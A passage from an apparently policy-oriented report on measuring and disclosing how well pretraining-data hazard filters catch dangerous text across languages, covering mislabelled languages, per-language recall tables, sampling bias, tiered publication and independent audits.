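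Closely related languages are a particular problem. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, examined the 26.5 million documents that FineWeb2 labels as Slovak. One rule flagged 0.12% of them as Czech, and another flagged 0.17% as a mixture of Czech and Slovak. A native speaker checked samples of both groups and found 53% of the first and 81% of the second defective. These are small shares, like the mislabelled text that Kreutzer and colleagues found in other collections, but 0.12% is six times the prevalence of targets in the invented corpus.

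Suppose another 200 targets in the invented corpus's language carry a neighbouring language's label, and the filter, using the neighbour's blocklist, removed 50 of them. Recall is 60% among correctly labelled targets but 1,250 / 2,200, or 57%, across the whole language. The team should report recall by label, because the filter acts on labels, and separately estimate how much text is mislabelled. If the developer trains on documents whose language the identifier could not determine, the report should include a row for them, so that every document counts exactly once.

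Some documents have no single correct label. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, for example, kept several labels for lines that were valid as both Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. Adding the script to the label, as in "Russian in Cyrillic", helps to rule out impossible combinations, according to *GlotCC* (2024). Mixed-language documents are harder because a standard identifier assigns one language to a whole text. In a study of chatbot conversations, *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) used a language model to list every language in each message. A filter team could instead run an identifier on each sentence and group mixed documents separately, which would also show whether the filter misses more of them.

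### A report for one language

A reader can judge a recall figure only if the report also describes how the team obtained it. For the invented corpus, using the two-phase method of an LLM judge and an expert, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 10,000,000 documents, with the identifier, its version and its threshold |
| Removed | 5,000 documents, of which 1,200 are targets |
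| Filter and definition | Version and date of each |
| Sampling design | 100,000 random kept documents, fixed in advance, first test of this version |
| Label source | LLM judge, then an expert who read the 107 flagged documents in translation |
| Labeller errors | Judge recognised 90 of 100 known translated targets |
| Recall | 61%, interval 43% to 79%, assuming the judge's sensitivity is exactly 90% |
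| Pooled estimate | None |
| Known gaps | No native informal documents in the test of the judge |

The sampling design matters as much as the number of labels. Kawano and colleagues simulated a survey of chatbot users in which dissatisfying answers were about twice as likely to get a label, then analysed the labels as if the answers had been chosen at random. As the sample grew, the bias remained but the confidence intervals narrowed, so they became less likely to contain the true value.

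The report should end by listing the languages the team did not measure and their share of the corpus. "We measured 17 languages, which make up 97% of the documents, and did not measure 23" is more informative than an average over the 17. The Forum similarly advises against giving evaluations a single aggregate score and recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, along with how often raters disagreed.

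Per-language reporting has a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to disclose their content-moderation staff for each official EU language, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. But Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy figures platforms have published so far essentially meaningless, and argues that removal counts are no substitute for precision, recall and prevalence. When Meta's removals of nudity and sexual content doubled in one quarter, nobody could tell from the count alone whether there was more such content, better detection or more mistaken removals. A sudden rise in the number of documents a hazard filter removes in one language could have the same three explanations.

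### Whether to publish

The case for publication is that nobody outside the company can otherwise check a claim that filtering works, so a weakness in one language could go unnoticed for years. Publication would also let speakers of a neglected language offer word lists or point out mistakes, and it would give the developer a reason to fix the filter in languages where it is weak.

The argument against publishing a table of the languages where the filter is weak is that it could help attackers guess which languages the model may have learned hazardous material from, and which kinds of web text the filter overlooks. The second could help even people who never use the model. However, the missed documents are already on the web, and an attacker with an open-weight model can question it in many languages without a table. The table saves that attacker some effort, which may matter more to an unskilled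 one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) offers a compromise between the two positions. It puts methods, limitations and main findings in a public tier, detailed results in a tier for trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, and specific vulnerabilities in a private tier. A developer could therefore publish its sampling method, the number of languages measured and their share of the corpus, but withhold the filter's recall for each language. It might also publish the lowest recall without naming the language, although a strict reading of the tiers could restrict that figure to trusted networks.

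The Forum suggests that information about a vulnerability can circulate more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months, but this part of the scheme doesn't suit filters well. Improving a filter doesn't change a model that has already trained on the documents the old filter missed. If the model's weights are public, copies remain in use indefinitely, so the table would stay sensitive for as long as the model is useful.

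The brief also reports a disagreement among experts. Some want more transparency than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders then have to trust that the developer looked hard enough. A developer who says it filtered out dangerous knowledge is making such a claim, and the filter's recall in each language is part of the evidence for it.

### Access for auditors

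Auditors could see the full table without the public seeing it. Zornetta (2026), writing about the audits that the Digital Services Act requires, argues that disclosures are meaningful only if they are reliable and independently verifiable. But Davy notes that the first audits and risk reports under the Act barely address how to measure whether moderation works. An agreement with auditors should therefore specify the measurement, such as recall in each tier 1 language with an exact interval.

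After the developer has frozen the filter, the auditors should draw their own random sample of the documents it kept and label at least part of that sample without seeing the developer's labels. They can also plant stand-in documents that the developer doesn't know about. They can do all of this on the developer's isolated machines and take away only counts, so that no hazardous text leaves those machines.

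Auditors will face the same shortage of native experts. If several developers used one auditor, a single Vietnamese-speaking specialist could serve all of them, although developers could share labels only where their corpora overlap and their definitions match. The Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes could bring native-speaking experts together and provide secure facilities for evaluations. An institute could do the same for filters, and it would have less reason than a developer to stop looking when a sample contains no missed text.
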